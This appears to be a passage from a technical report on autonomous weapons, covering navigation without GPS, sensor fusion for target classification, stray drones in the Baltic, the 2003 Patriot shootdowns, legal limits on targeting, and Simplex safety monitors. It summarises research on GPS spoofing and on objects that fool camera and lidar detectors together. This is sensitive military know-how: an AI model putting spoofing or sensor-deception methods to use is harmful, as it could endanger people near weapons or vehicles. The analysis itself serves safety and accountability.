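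A second position source that never uses GPS data is more dependable. If matching the ground below to a stored map typically locates the drone to within 40 metres, and GPS puts it 400 metres from that position, the disagreement is obvious however slowly it arose. Designers therefore have to run at least one estimate that GPS never corrects. If they feed everything into one filter, a false GPS signal also corrupts the estimate meant to check it. As with the altimeters, it takes a third source to tell which of the two is wrong.

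An independent source of position also matters when GPS returns after jamming. By then the inertial estimate may be uncertain by a kilometre or more, so even a large disagreement with GPS gives the filter little basis for rejecting a wrong GPS position.

### Measuring movement with a camera

Visual odometry estimates how far a drone has moved by following features from one camera image to the next. When combined with an inertial unit, it is called visual-inertial odometry. Its error grows mainly with distance flown, much more slowly than the error of an inertial unit alone, which grows with the square or cube of time.

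*Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył* (Łysoń, 2026) describes a test in which the US Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace flew a ScanEagle reconnaissance drone for six hours over the Pacific near San Clemente Island, California. Open water makes navigation by camera difficult because a camera tracking moving waves will misjudge the drone's own motion. Rhoman reports a drift of less than 0.5 per cent of the distance flown without GPS, or less than 500 metres over 100 kilometres. The testers did not specify how long they simulated the loss of GPS, and published no detailed results for night, heavy rain or rough seas.

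Odometry is enough when a vehicle only needs its position relative to something its camera can see. According to Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the US Navy has flown a drone without GPS and landed it on moving ships using software that tracks the ship's motion. But a weapon that must stay inside a permitted area needs its position on the map. According to *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), even an accurately measured relative path doesn't guarantee arrival at the destination. An error in the starting point or heading shifts or rotates the whole path.

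### Matching the ground to a stored map

To stop the drift, the weapon has to recognise a place. The obvious method is to compare camera images with satellite pictures, but Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, note that differences in season, light and viewpoint, as well as the age of the map, can upset the comparison. They propose matching lasting structures such as roads, railways and waterways instead. Their best variants ranked the right place first about 95 per cent of the time in 220 synthetic trials, but the study included no flight tests.

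*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) uses real footage from seven flights over the Denver area at about 100 metres. The software, which needs no compass, finds buildings in the images, draws triangles between neighbouring ones and searches a public database of building outlines for the same pattern of triangles and building shapes. Searching within a radius of nine kilometres, it located all seven flights, while two earlier methods located none. Within 12 kilometres, among up to 277,000 buildings, it located five. Across all search areas, the final errors of the successful runs were between 4.3 and 40.7 metres.

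The drone flew in favourable conditions, near midday and mostly in fair weather, over suburbs full of distinctive buildings. On one flight, several days after snowfall, the software misidentified patches of snow as roofs. It found the correct location, lost it and recovered it only later. Reliability also drops when buildings are missing from the database or recorded in the wrong place. The trial did not cover a bombarded town, where the database would presumably contain the same kinds of errors, and more of them as the fighting went on.

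Lidar can match a drone's surroundings to a map without daylight. Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, entered a drone in a German competition that required flying a nine-kilometre course across an airbase, below 25 metres and without GPS. The drone used lidar to build a height map of its surroundings and matched the edges of trees and buildings to official survey data. Its position error stayed at or below about 11 metres in the competition flights, compared with up to 53 metres for odometry corrected by compass alone. In two flights, map matching increased the error by one or two metres, which is within the uncertainty of the reference track the team had reconstructed by hand. In a separate test, the team gave the drone a starting position that was 32 metres off, and it reduced the error to about 4 metres once trees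 were in view.

The competition also shows that low flight without GPS was still hard in 2025. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously. Matching against satellite images was highly unreliable so close to the ground. The winners' longest flight was 1.4 kilometres, and their flights usually ended because the battery ran down. The lidar found few edges over open fields, so the drone fell back on odometry. The compass was off by up to 30 degrees near reinforced concrete. The visual odometry deteriorated sharply when the vibration damping failed.

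Map matching is also difficult for a Kalman filter. The filter keeps a single best position with a symmetrical margin of error, but rows of houses look alike, so a match may fit several places. Werner and colleagues instead used a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions, moves them all according to the odometry and gradually drops those that fit the map badly. The drone takes the centre of the largest cluster as its position. While two clusters remain, it may be following the wrong one, which is more dangerous than having a wide margin of error around the right place.

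Terrain matching works on a larger scale. A radar altimeter records the rise and fall of the ground along the route, and the computer searches an elevation map for that profile. Cruise missiles have navigated this way since the 1980s. It works at night and through smoke, but *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Improved Magnetic Navigation* (2026) notes that it degrades over flat surfaces such as seas and deserts, and that the altimeter's emissions may reveal the aircraft.

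### Magnetic fields and stars

Rocks in the Earth's crust distort the magnetic field by some 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, against a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The distortions are stable and geologists have mapped many of them, so a navigation system can estimate its position by comparing readings from a sensitive magnetometer with the map. This is difficult because the vehicle's own magnetic interference can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the signal.

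The most detailed recent figures come from flights by Muradoğlu and colleagues, who all work for the Australian company that makes the system. In February 2025 they flew more than 6,700 kilometres over New South Wales. At the end of a 365-kilometre flight, the inertial unit's position was off by 19.3 kilometres and the magnetic matching position by 515 metres. The best result, an error of 22 metres, used the three-dimensional velocity measurement, which an aircraft fully cut off from GPS would not have had. Over a distance of 580 kilometres at 16,000 to 18,000 feet, the error was two kilometres. These trials therefore suggest an error of several hundred metres to two kilometres for a weapon without GPS.

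Other tests support this. In 2021 an F-16 achieved an accuracy of about 50 metres over an hour and a half, according to *Towards unified Geophysical Data Requirements for Magnetic Navigation (MagNav)* (2026), but the positions were calculated after the flight. Elezhar (2026), in *‘MagNav’ Sharpens Aircraft Navigation by 89% During Four-Hour GPS-Free Flight*, reports an improvement of 89 per cent. If that means 89 per cent less error, it would still leave an error of more than one kilometre where it would otherwise have been ten. Singsit (2026), in *US DIU quantum sensing flight test advances GPS-free aircraft navigation*, reports that the US Defense Innovation Unit has flight-tested a system intended for the open ocean. Magnetic navigation would be most useful there because cameras and terrain matching have no landmarks to use, but Muradoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that the distortions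 are often smaller over the ocean and public maps are sparse.

A star camera measures the directions of known stars and compares them with the local vertical to estimate its position. It emits nothing and doesn't rely on a signal that can be jammed. But an error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in the inertial unit's estimate of the vertical shifts the position fix by 1.85 kilometres. Clouds block the view, and daylight makes most stars hard to detect.

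The table sets these aids against the conditions that most often disable them. It assumes an ordinary daylight camera.

| Aid | Night | Snow cover | Open sea | Smoke or fog | Destroyed or new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | Fails | Weak on even snow | Waves mislead it | Fails | Little affected |
| Camera matched to map | Fails | False or hidden landmarks | No landmarks | Fails | Degrades |
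| Lidar matched to height map | Works | Mostly works | No landmarks | Degrades or fails | Degrades |
| Radar terrain matching | Works | Mostly works | No relief | Works | Little affected |
| Magnetic map | Works | Works | Weaker signal, poorer maps | Works | Little affected |
| Star camera | Works under clear sky | Works under clear sky | Works under clear sky | Fails | Unaffected |

A drone with visual odometry, image matching and lidar may have only one real backup, because smoke can disable all three. Magnetic matching fails for different reasons from optical methods, and Muradoğlu and colleagues recommend combining the two. The combination would still be less accurate than GPS in many places, and a geofence has to allow for that. If the typical error is 500 metres, a boundary that the weapon must be very unlikely to cross needs a margin of about 1.5 kilometres.

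### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly jamming can make a weapon that depends on GPS inaccurate. Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS and an inertial unit, hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate was 6 per cent, because Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare, according to written testimony that Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave to Congress in 2024. An inertial unit cheap and rugged enough to fire from a gun evidently could not make up for the loss of GPS.

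The Excalibur figures measure a loss of effectiveness, and the shells that missed mostly fell near a battlefield. Long-range drones pose a different danger because they may fly for hours after their navigation goes wrong. The drones that Russia and Ukraine send at each other's refineries, ports and power stations generally fly to coordinates chosen before launch, so most are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But they navigate in much the same way as autonomous weapons, and those that stray are the best available evidence of what happens when that navigation fails.

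### Drones that strayed into neighbouring states

In August 2025 a drone crashed and exploded in a field in southern Estonia. The Estonian security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming and spoofing had pushed off its route. On the night of 9 September 2025 Russian drones entered Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk counted 19 airspace violations, and NATO aircraft shot down several of the drones. Polish ministers called the incursion deliberate. Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said jamming had made them lose their way. The number of drones makes an accident less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because one jammer can mislead every drone that flies past it.

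The incursions became frequent in 2026. Defence Minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times, on 12 different days, and that six had come down in the country (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in March, and a Romanian aircraft shot another down in May. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes on Russia on the night before 11 November, and that others had reached Finland earlier in the year.

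The drones crossed the borders, and some fell and caused damage, but it is much less clear why. Tricarico (2026), in *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*, presents the flights as part of Russia's electronic warfare. Herem is more careful and lists several possible causes, including human or technical errors in setting the route and the effects of Russian air defences, which could mean electronic interference or physical damage. He said there was no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached the Estonian village of Krabi on 11 November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Ukraine denies having deliberately routed drones through Estonia, and no evidence from the wreckage contradicts this.

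Sometimes even a drone's owner is unknown. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that a drone briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November, and that the Latvian military sent up an interceptor, which returned without identifying where the drone came from. Flight paths are also ambiguous evidence. Myronyshena (2026) describes in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* how, on 1 September, a drone heading for the Estonian city of Narva turned back towards Russia before the border, and another entered the country further south half an hour later. A wrongly entered waypoint, a spoofed receiver or a damaged control surface could produce such a track. A surviving log of the gaps between predicted and measured position would help distinguish these causes, since spoofing should leave traces there that a wrong waypoint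 would not.

Herem sees no reason to doubt Ukraine's account, because thousands of drones attacked targets in Russia near Estonia over the same period. If there were at least 2,000, fewer than one in 50 strayed into Estonia. This figure understates how often navigation failed, because it excludes drones that strayed in other directions and Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. It also depends on where the targets lie, so it is a poor guide to how the same drones would perform elsewhere.

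### The RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed a largely undamaged American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone. The United States acknowledged that it had lost one. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had used false GPS signals to make the drone land there while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Nobody has published flight data or receiver records that would show which account is correct.

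There are reasons to doubt that spoofing brought down the RQ-170. A military drone would be expected to use encrypted GPS signals and carry a good inertial unit, both of which make it harder to impose a false position. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas took control of a small civilian helicopter drone by spoofing, with its owner's permission, but this proved the principle only for unencrypted receivers. The RQ-170's condition is weak evidence of spoofing, since a drone that had lost contact and was following its own programme might also have come down fairly intact.

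## Classification: combining cameras, microphones, lidar and radar

A weapon that has navigated to the right area must still distinguish its target from everything else there. Sensors can check one another here too, but each measures a different property of an object, and software must infer from those properties what the object is.

### What each sensor adds

A camera is usually the only sensor that can pick up a red cross painted on a vehicle. An infrared camera helps distinguish a tank with a running engine from a wooden dummy, unless the dummy contains a heater. Lidar measures an object's dimensions, so it can distinguish a real vehicle from a flat picture of one. Radar uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from the sensor. Wheels, tracks and rotor blades move at different speeds from the rest of the vehicle and leave a recognisable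 pattern in the echo.

The properties these sensors measure narrow down the type of object, but often don't settle whether it is a legitimate target. The American M113 armoured carrier also serves as an ambulance, with much the same hull, engine and tracks. Lidar, radar and a microphone could all correctly indicate an M113, and the decision would still depend on whether a camera can detect the red cross. Counting the sensors that agree would exaggerate the evidence that the vehicle is a legitimate target, because only the camera can help show whether it is an ambulance.

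### Acoustic sensing

An engine or propeller produces a tone with overtones at multiples of its frequency. The pattern differs between a small drone engine and a lorry's diesel, and a classifier can compare it with recordings. Microphones work in the dark and can pick up a vehicle behind trees. Two of them also give a direction. If they stand a distance d apart and a sound reaches one of them a time τ after the other, then

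sin θ = cτ / d

where c is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, and θ is the angle between the source and straight ahead. With microphones one metre apart, a delay of one millisecond puts the source about 20 degrees to one side.

Sound travels slowly, which limits how useful that direction is. When a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour is 3.4 kilometres away, its noise takes ten seconds to arrive, and by then the drone has moved 500 metres.

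Ukraine gets round this by using many microphones. Its Sky Fortress network listens for Russian attack drones that fly too low for many radars. General James Hecker, then commander of US Air Forces in Europe, said in 2024 that it had almost 10,000 microphones, at roughly $400 to $1,000 each. Computers combine the microphones' data into a track and send it to mobile gun crews, who in one raid shot down 80 of 84 drones. That figure measures the whole defence, including the gunners, and Hecker gave no false-alarm rate for the microphones. The network's task is also easier than an autonomous weapon's, because the microphones are fixed at known positions, they listen for a few loud engine types, and people decide whether to fire.

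A drone's engine drowns out much of what an onboard microphone could hear. The American BAT, an anti-tank munition of the 1990s, avoided this by gliding without an engine. It used microphones to find moving armour and an infrared seeker to home in on it. This division seems sensible, because sound is poor evidence of who is making it. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that has learned to treat loud noise as a sign of the enemy and so attacks building sites and firework displays.

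### Raw data, learned features or final decisions

Designers can combine sensors at three levels. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls these early, mid-level and late fusion.

Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data, for example by overlaying lidar points on the camera image and passing both to a single neural network. This preserves the most information, so a faint shape and a faint echo in the same place can together justify a detection that neither would justify alone. It requires the sensors to be precisely aligned, since an error of one degree shifts the overlay by about 17 metres at a distance of one kilometre.

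In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, which reduces the data to learned features, long lists of numbers that proved useful in training. Another network combines the lists. Most recent designs work this way because data from one sensor can help interpret data from another, while each sensor keeps its specialised processing.

In late fusion, software processes each sensor's data separately and combines the outputs near the end. This loses faint clues that fell below each sensor's threshold. Cao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that combining final decisions by fixed rules makes a system easier to debug and lets designers write safety rules into it directly. Khan, Islam and Hasan warn in *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, that an opponent can deceive the sensors one by one and that the fusion logic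 is a new point of failure.

In a weapon, late fusion has the further advantage of keeping a separate classification from each sensor, so a monitor can detect when the radar and camera classifications conflict. Driving tests do not measure this advantage. A network that fuses features may produce only one classification with one confidence figure. A designer could use feature fusion to find candidate targets and then require separately trained classifiers to confirm them, although this would reject some real targets.

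### How much a second sensor is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is for a valid target. Suppose that one object in 100 in the search area is a valid target, and that a sensor raises an alarm for 95 per cent of targets and 5 per cent of everything else. Among 10,000 objects, the 100 targets set off 95 alarms and the 9,900 other objects set off 495, so about 16 per cent of alarms are for valid targets.

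P(target, given one alarm) = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 per cent

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent, both sensors will raise an alarm for about 90 of the targets and only about 25 of the other objects.

P(target, given two alarms) = 90.25 / (90.25 + 24.75) ≈ 78 per cent

If the two sensors always make the same errors, the second raises an alarm exactly when the first does, so the counts remain 95 and 495 and confidence stays at 16 per cent. Two identical cameras looking at the same decoy come close to this. Partial overlap also reduces the benefit of a second sensor. If the sensors share a tenth of their errors, two alarms give about 57 per cent confidence.

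The same calculation is quicker in odds. The initial odds of a target are 1 to 99, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If a working independent sensor raises no alarm, the odds are divided by 19, which brings the confidence after one alarm back down to 1 per cent. But a sensor blocked by smoke should leave the odds unchanged, because it would raise no alarm whether or not a target was there. Fusion software therefore has to distinguish a sensor that detected nothing from one that was blocked, and experiments show that it often does not.

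### Bad weather and missing sensors

Most of the experiments use data from self-driving cars. Researchers score the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. According to *SAMFusion* (2025), which combines two kinds of camera with lidar and radar, developers have typically tested fusion methods only in fair weather.

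Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar with radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF. They used recordings from real snow, rain, sleet and fog, and sorted the results by how much of the camera image the weather had obscured. The table gives the scores for locating cars on a map of the surroundings.

| Detector and sensors | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
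|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera added with reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added with reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The camera helped when its view was clear but made detection worse when it was not. Adding it lowered 3D-LRF's score by about a third when the image was fully obscured. The reliability map, which estimates how reliable each part of the image is, recovered nearly all of that loss. It worked because Park and colleagues had labelled the training images as clean, mixed or noisy. Training the network to detect cars was evidently not enough for it to learn when the camera is unreliable, since L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4 when the network learned the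 map without those labels.

Losing one sensor can disable a detector that combines several. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) compared seven standard detectors that combine cameras with lidar and score between 67 and 71 when both work. Without the cameras, they still scored 56 to 62. Without the lidar, all seven fell to 0.0 or 0.1, even though the cameras worked perfectly and a camera-only detector can score about 33. The networks had learned to depend so heavily on lidar that the cameras provided no backup, and nobody could have known this from a list of the sensors on board.

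Redesigning a detector and training it with missing sensors can make its cameras a usable backup for lidar. Zhang and colleagues added a separate path for camera data through the network and removed one sensor in half of the training examples. Three detectors redesigned this way scored 33 to 35 without lidar, about the same as a camera alone, and slightly more than before with both sensors working. Removing sensors in training worked badly without the redesign. One detector scored only 12 without lidar, and its score with both sensors fell from 67 to 56. *MambaFusion* (2026), another system trained for missing sensors, keeps 85 per cent of its normal score without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar.

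Fusion can also perform worse than one of its sensors alone. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors in five levels of simulated snow. At the second-highest level, a lidar-only detector scored 11.9, while three standard fusion detectors scored between 7.0 and 7.6. The redesigned versions reached 12.1 to 12.8. At the highest level, no detector scored above 2.6, because the simulated snow degraded cameras and lidar together. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same problem in software that labels a whole scene, where a failing sensor or a gradual shift in alignment can lower scores by 5 to 16 points. Vibration or a violent launch could plausibly cause such a shift in a weapon.

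Another remedy is to predict the missing data from what the sensors recorded moments before. *ModalPatch* (2026) reports average gains of 4.7 points when sensors drop out 10 per cent of the time and 11.1 points at 30 per cent. This is useful for a car that has to keep steering, but it could be misleading in a weapon, because a prediction based on old readings is not new evidence and should not count as confirmation from a second sensor.

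Zhou and colleagues tested cameras combined with radar. In two object detectors, the mildest of three levels of simulated motion blur cut the score by 14 and 20 per cent, and the strongest cut it by 25 per cent in both. Deleting 70 per cent of the radar points lowered it by less than 3 per cent. This small drop reflects how little the radar contributes rather than robustness. The software typically uses the camera to propose objects and keeps only the radar points that match them, so the radar cannot do much to correct the camera.

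### Deliberate deception

Sensor fusion protects against deception only if an opponent cannot deceive every sensor at once. Cao and colleagues were the first to test this for self-driving cars. They designed objects whose shape made both the camera and the lidar software fail to detect them. Three types of object, each tried in 100 recorded road scenes, went undetected more than 90 per cent of the time. A printed version went undetected by a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames, and by both sensors at 85 to 90 per cent of positions in a miniature set-up. The team assumed full knowledge of the car's software, which an enemy may not have.

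Later work removed some of these limits. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a 2022 study in which false lidar signals deceived all eight algorithms tested, including some that also used cameras, and a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar together with a single object. The attack in *Agent-OBJ* (2026) requires only the confidence that the software reports, not knowledge of its inner workings. The paper notes that deceiving several sensors is harder than deceiving one, but that disturbing one sensor can be enough to disrupt the fused result.

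An opponent can also make sensors detect something that is not there, which is the more dangerous error for a weapon. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports that a coordinated deception of camera and lidar succeeded in 85.5 per cent of 400 simulated runs. The simulation left out sensor noise, changing light and the difficulty of timing. The deception fooled a detector that uses only lidar data, so the result is weaker evidence about fusion than the success rate suggests.

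The obvious defence against a false lidar object is to compare the sensors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) observes that a thermal camera pointed at such an object would register only the temperature of the background. It also warns that a simple check would discard real obstacles that an ordinary camera misses in poor light, so a car might hit them. An attack drone can tolerate a strict check, but the check must not discard a bystander whom only one sensor has detected. The drone should therefore require confirmation only for evidence that favours attacking.

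### From cars to weapons

Khan and colleagues limited their review to road vehicles because drones often have different and sometimes simpler sensors. A car uses several cameras, and often lidar and radar, to detect objects tens of metres away at ground level. A loitering munition typically has a daylight camera and an infrared camera, which view the ground from above and from much further away. Car makers can also collect millions of pictures of ordinary traffic, while pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle, camouflaged and half hidden, are scarce.

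The scores therefore predict a weapon's performance poorly. They also weigh errors differently, because average precision combines missed objects and false detections in one number. The way these networks fail probably does transfer to weapons. Networks that learn from examples come to rely on whichever sensor was most useful in training, and nothing in the driving experiments suggests that this happens only on roads. A weapons buyer could reasonably ask for the same tests on the weapon's own sensors and targets, with each sensor removed or obscured in turn.

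### Calibration, unfamiliar objects and abstention

A classifier usually reports a confidence with each label. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80 per cent of the cases where it reports 80 per cent. To measure calibration, engineers group its answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports an average gap of 16.5 percentage points for one image classifier. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single constant, chosen using images not used in training, reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

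The correction works only on images similar to those used for calibration. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that good calibration on ordinary test images does not carry over to distorted ones. Calibration also depends on how common targets are, as in the earlier case of the drone that strayed over a town. If engineers calibrate the sensor from the Bayesian example on a range where half of all objects are targets, it will still report 95 per cent confidence in an area where only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

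The weights inside a fusion network cannot replace calibrated confidence estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' redesign, one coefficient sets how much the image processing relies on lidar guidance. It averaged 0.81 when both sensors worked and 0.49 when the lidar had failed completely. They state that the coefficient is not a calibrated estimate of reliability, and a monitor that treated it as one would rate a dead sensor as about half reliable.

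A classifier trained on tanks and lorries will normally give any other object the closest label it has. Designers therefore add a detector that compares each picture with the training data to identify unfamiliar inputs. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that the best such detector, given one familiar and one unfamiliar picture from two similar collections, ranked the unfamiliar one as stranger 96 per cent of the time, up from 85 per cent for earlier methods. Some methods can get the order wrong. When Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, the models rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than those photographs.

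Abstention, a classifier's refusal to decide when its evidence is too weak, turns these estimates into a rule. If attacking the wrong object is C times as bad as missing a target, the weapon should attack only when

P(target) > C / (1 + C)

For C = 99 the threshold is 99 per cent. In the Bayesian example, two independent alarms fall well short of that, and three reach only 98.6 per cent. The choice of C is a judgement for commanders and lawyers, and test data cannot determine it.

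With a strict threshold, a classifier refuses to label many images. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 per cent on a standard image test, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. The classifier had to refuse about 40 per cent of the images. The guarantee also assumed that new images resemble those used to set the threshold, so abstention is least dependable against an enemy who is trying to produce unfamiliar ones.

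### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, the best-documented examples of these problems in combat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. At odds of 1 to 4,000, one alarm from the sensor in the Bayesian example would be right 0.5 per cent of the time, and two independent alarms would be right 8 per cent of the time.

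*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), an Army Research Laboratory study, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine destroyed missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. Two errors in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but 18 per cent of the engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The Tornado, a British bomber, was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts the loss at 02:48 local time on 23 March, a day earlier than Scharre's account. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as coming straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The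 inquiry concluded that the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Three other sources could have corrected the radar's error, but none was available. Allied aircraft carry identification friend or foe transponders, which reply to an electronic challenge. The Tornado's encrypted transponder did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use the simpler unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

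Patriot's software also counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. How much a missing reply should count depends on how often friendly transponders fail. Hypothetically, if no missile ever answers and 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but if half of friendly aircraft fail to answer, it only doubles them. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted system had performed very poorly in the war, so a missing reply deserved much less weight.

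The crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The contributory factors it listed included the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing codes and links, and the planning of air routes. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure.

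On 2 April, Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, citing a US Central Command summary, reports that two batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers violated launch procedures. The summary, published some 20 months later, did not explain the misidentification. Both batteries used the same type of radar and much the same software. If a shared weakness caused the error, the second battery's agreement added little evidence that the classification was correct, as with the coinciding sensors in the Bayesian example.

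In this case, there was no track from a different kind of sensor to check against. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft lacked the data links and software to match one another's tracks, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The board recommended fixing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over Patriot's automatic functions.

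Neither misclassification should have surprised the Army. Hawley writes that operational tests had already shown the software confusing one kind of air target with another. Upgrades did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The problem persists in other systems more than 20 years later. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy cruiser shot down a Super Hornet from the carrier it was escorting.

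### What no sensor measures

A transponder can report that an aircraft is friendly, but many of the facts that decide whether an attack on a person is lawful have no such signal. The law of war protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Critics of autonomous weapons object that these legal conditions depend on intention and context, and that no sensor measures them.

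The objection holds even if every sensor is accurate. Suppose a weapon's camera, infrared camera and lidar all correctly show a soldier lying still beside a rifle. If a wounded soldier and one waiting in ambush are equally likely to produce these readings, the readings don't change the odds between the two, and a hundred more sensors wouldn't either. Better sensors help only where the difference between a lawful target and a protected person can be physically detected. Raised hands or a white flag may indicate surrender, but people surrender in many ways, and an enemy can feign surrender.

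People also misidentify targets. In 1994 two American fighter pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq as Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy pilot, uses the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) to argue that human control does not guarantee correct identification. She would allow autonomous weapons to seek moving targets only after tests had shown them to be significantly better than people, and she thought computer vision was then far from meeting that standard. But a munition with limited fuel has fewer ways to check a target's identity than a soldier on the ground, who can sometimes shout a warning, ask a question or wait.

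The usual reply is to restrict such weapons to targeting objects. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A warship or an air-defence radar can meet that test, and sensors can measure the ship's size or the radar's signal. Cummings also considers autonomy reliable against fixed, well-mapped targets, but acknowledges that these make up only a small percentage of targets.

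Restricting the targets reduces the problem but does not remove it. A tank crew can surrender, villagers can be sheltering beside a radar, and even a fixed target can be the wrong one. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon because planners had supplied its coordinates instead of those of a Yugoslav supply warehouse. The restriction helps least with ordinary vehicles, because armies and farmers drive the same pickup trucks and even a classifier that identifies the model perfectly cannot tell whose truck it is.

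## How the weapon detects its own failure and decides to stop

An autonomous weapon's navigation filter and target classifier can report high confidence when they are wrong, so designers add a monitor, a small program or circuit that compares the weapon's behaviour with a few fixed limits and takes over when a limit is near. Because the monitor is small, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the software it oversees.

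### The Simplex architecture

Airliners already pair a complex controller with a simpler one. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777's main controller optimises flight over a wide range of conditions, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

Control engineers proposed a general form of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in 1998. A complex controller runs the system most of the time and may contain parts that nobody can fully verify, such as neural networks. A backup controller runs in parallel and always has a safe response ready. When a monitor detects that the system is about to break a safety limit, a switch gives control to the backup.

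The monitor has to switch to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. If a diving drone needs 200 metres of height to pull out, a monitor that switches at 150 metres will detect the danger correctly but too late to prevent a crash. Engineers therefore calculate the set of states from which the backup can recover, and make the monitor switch before the system leaves that set.

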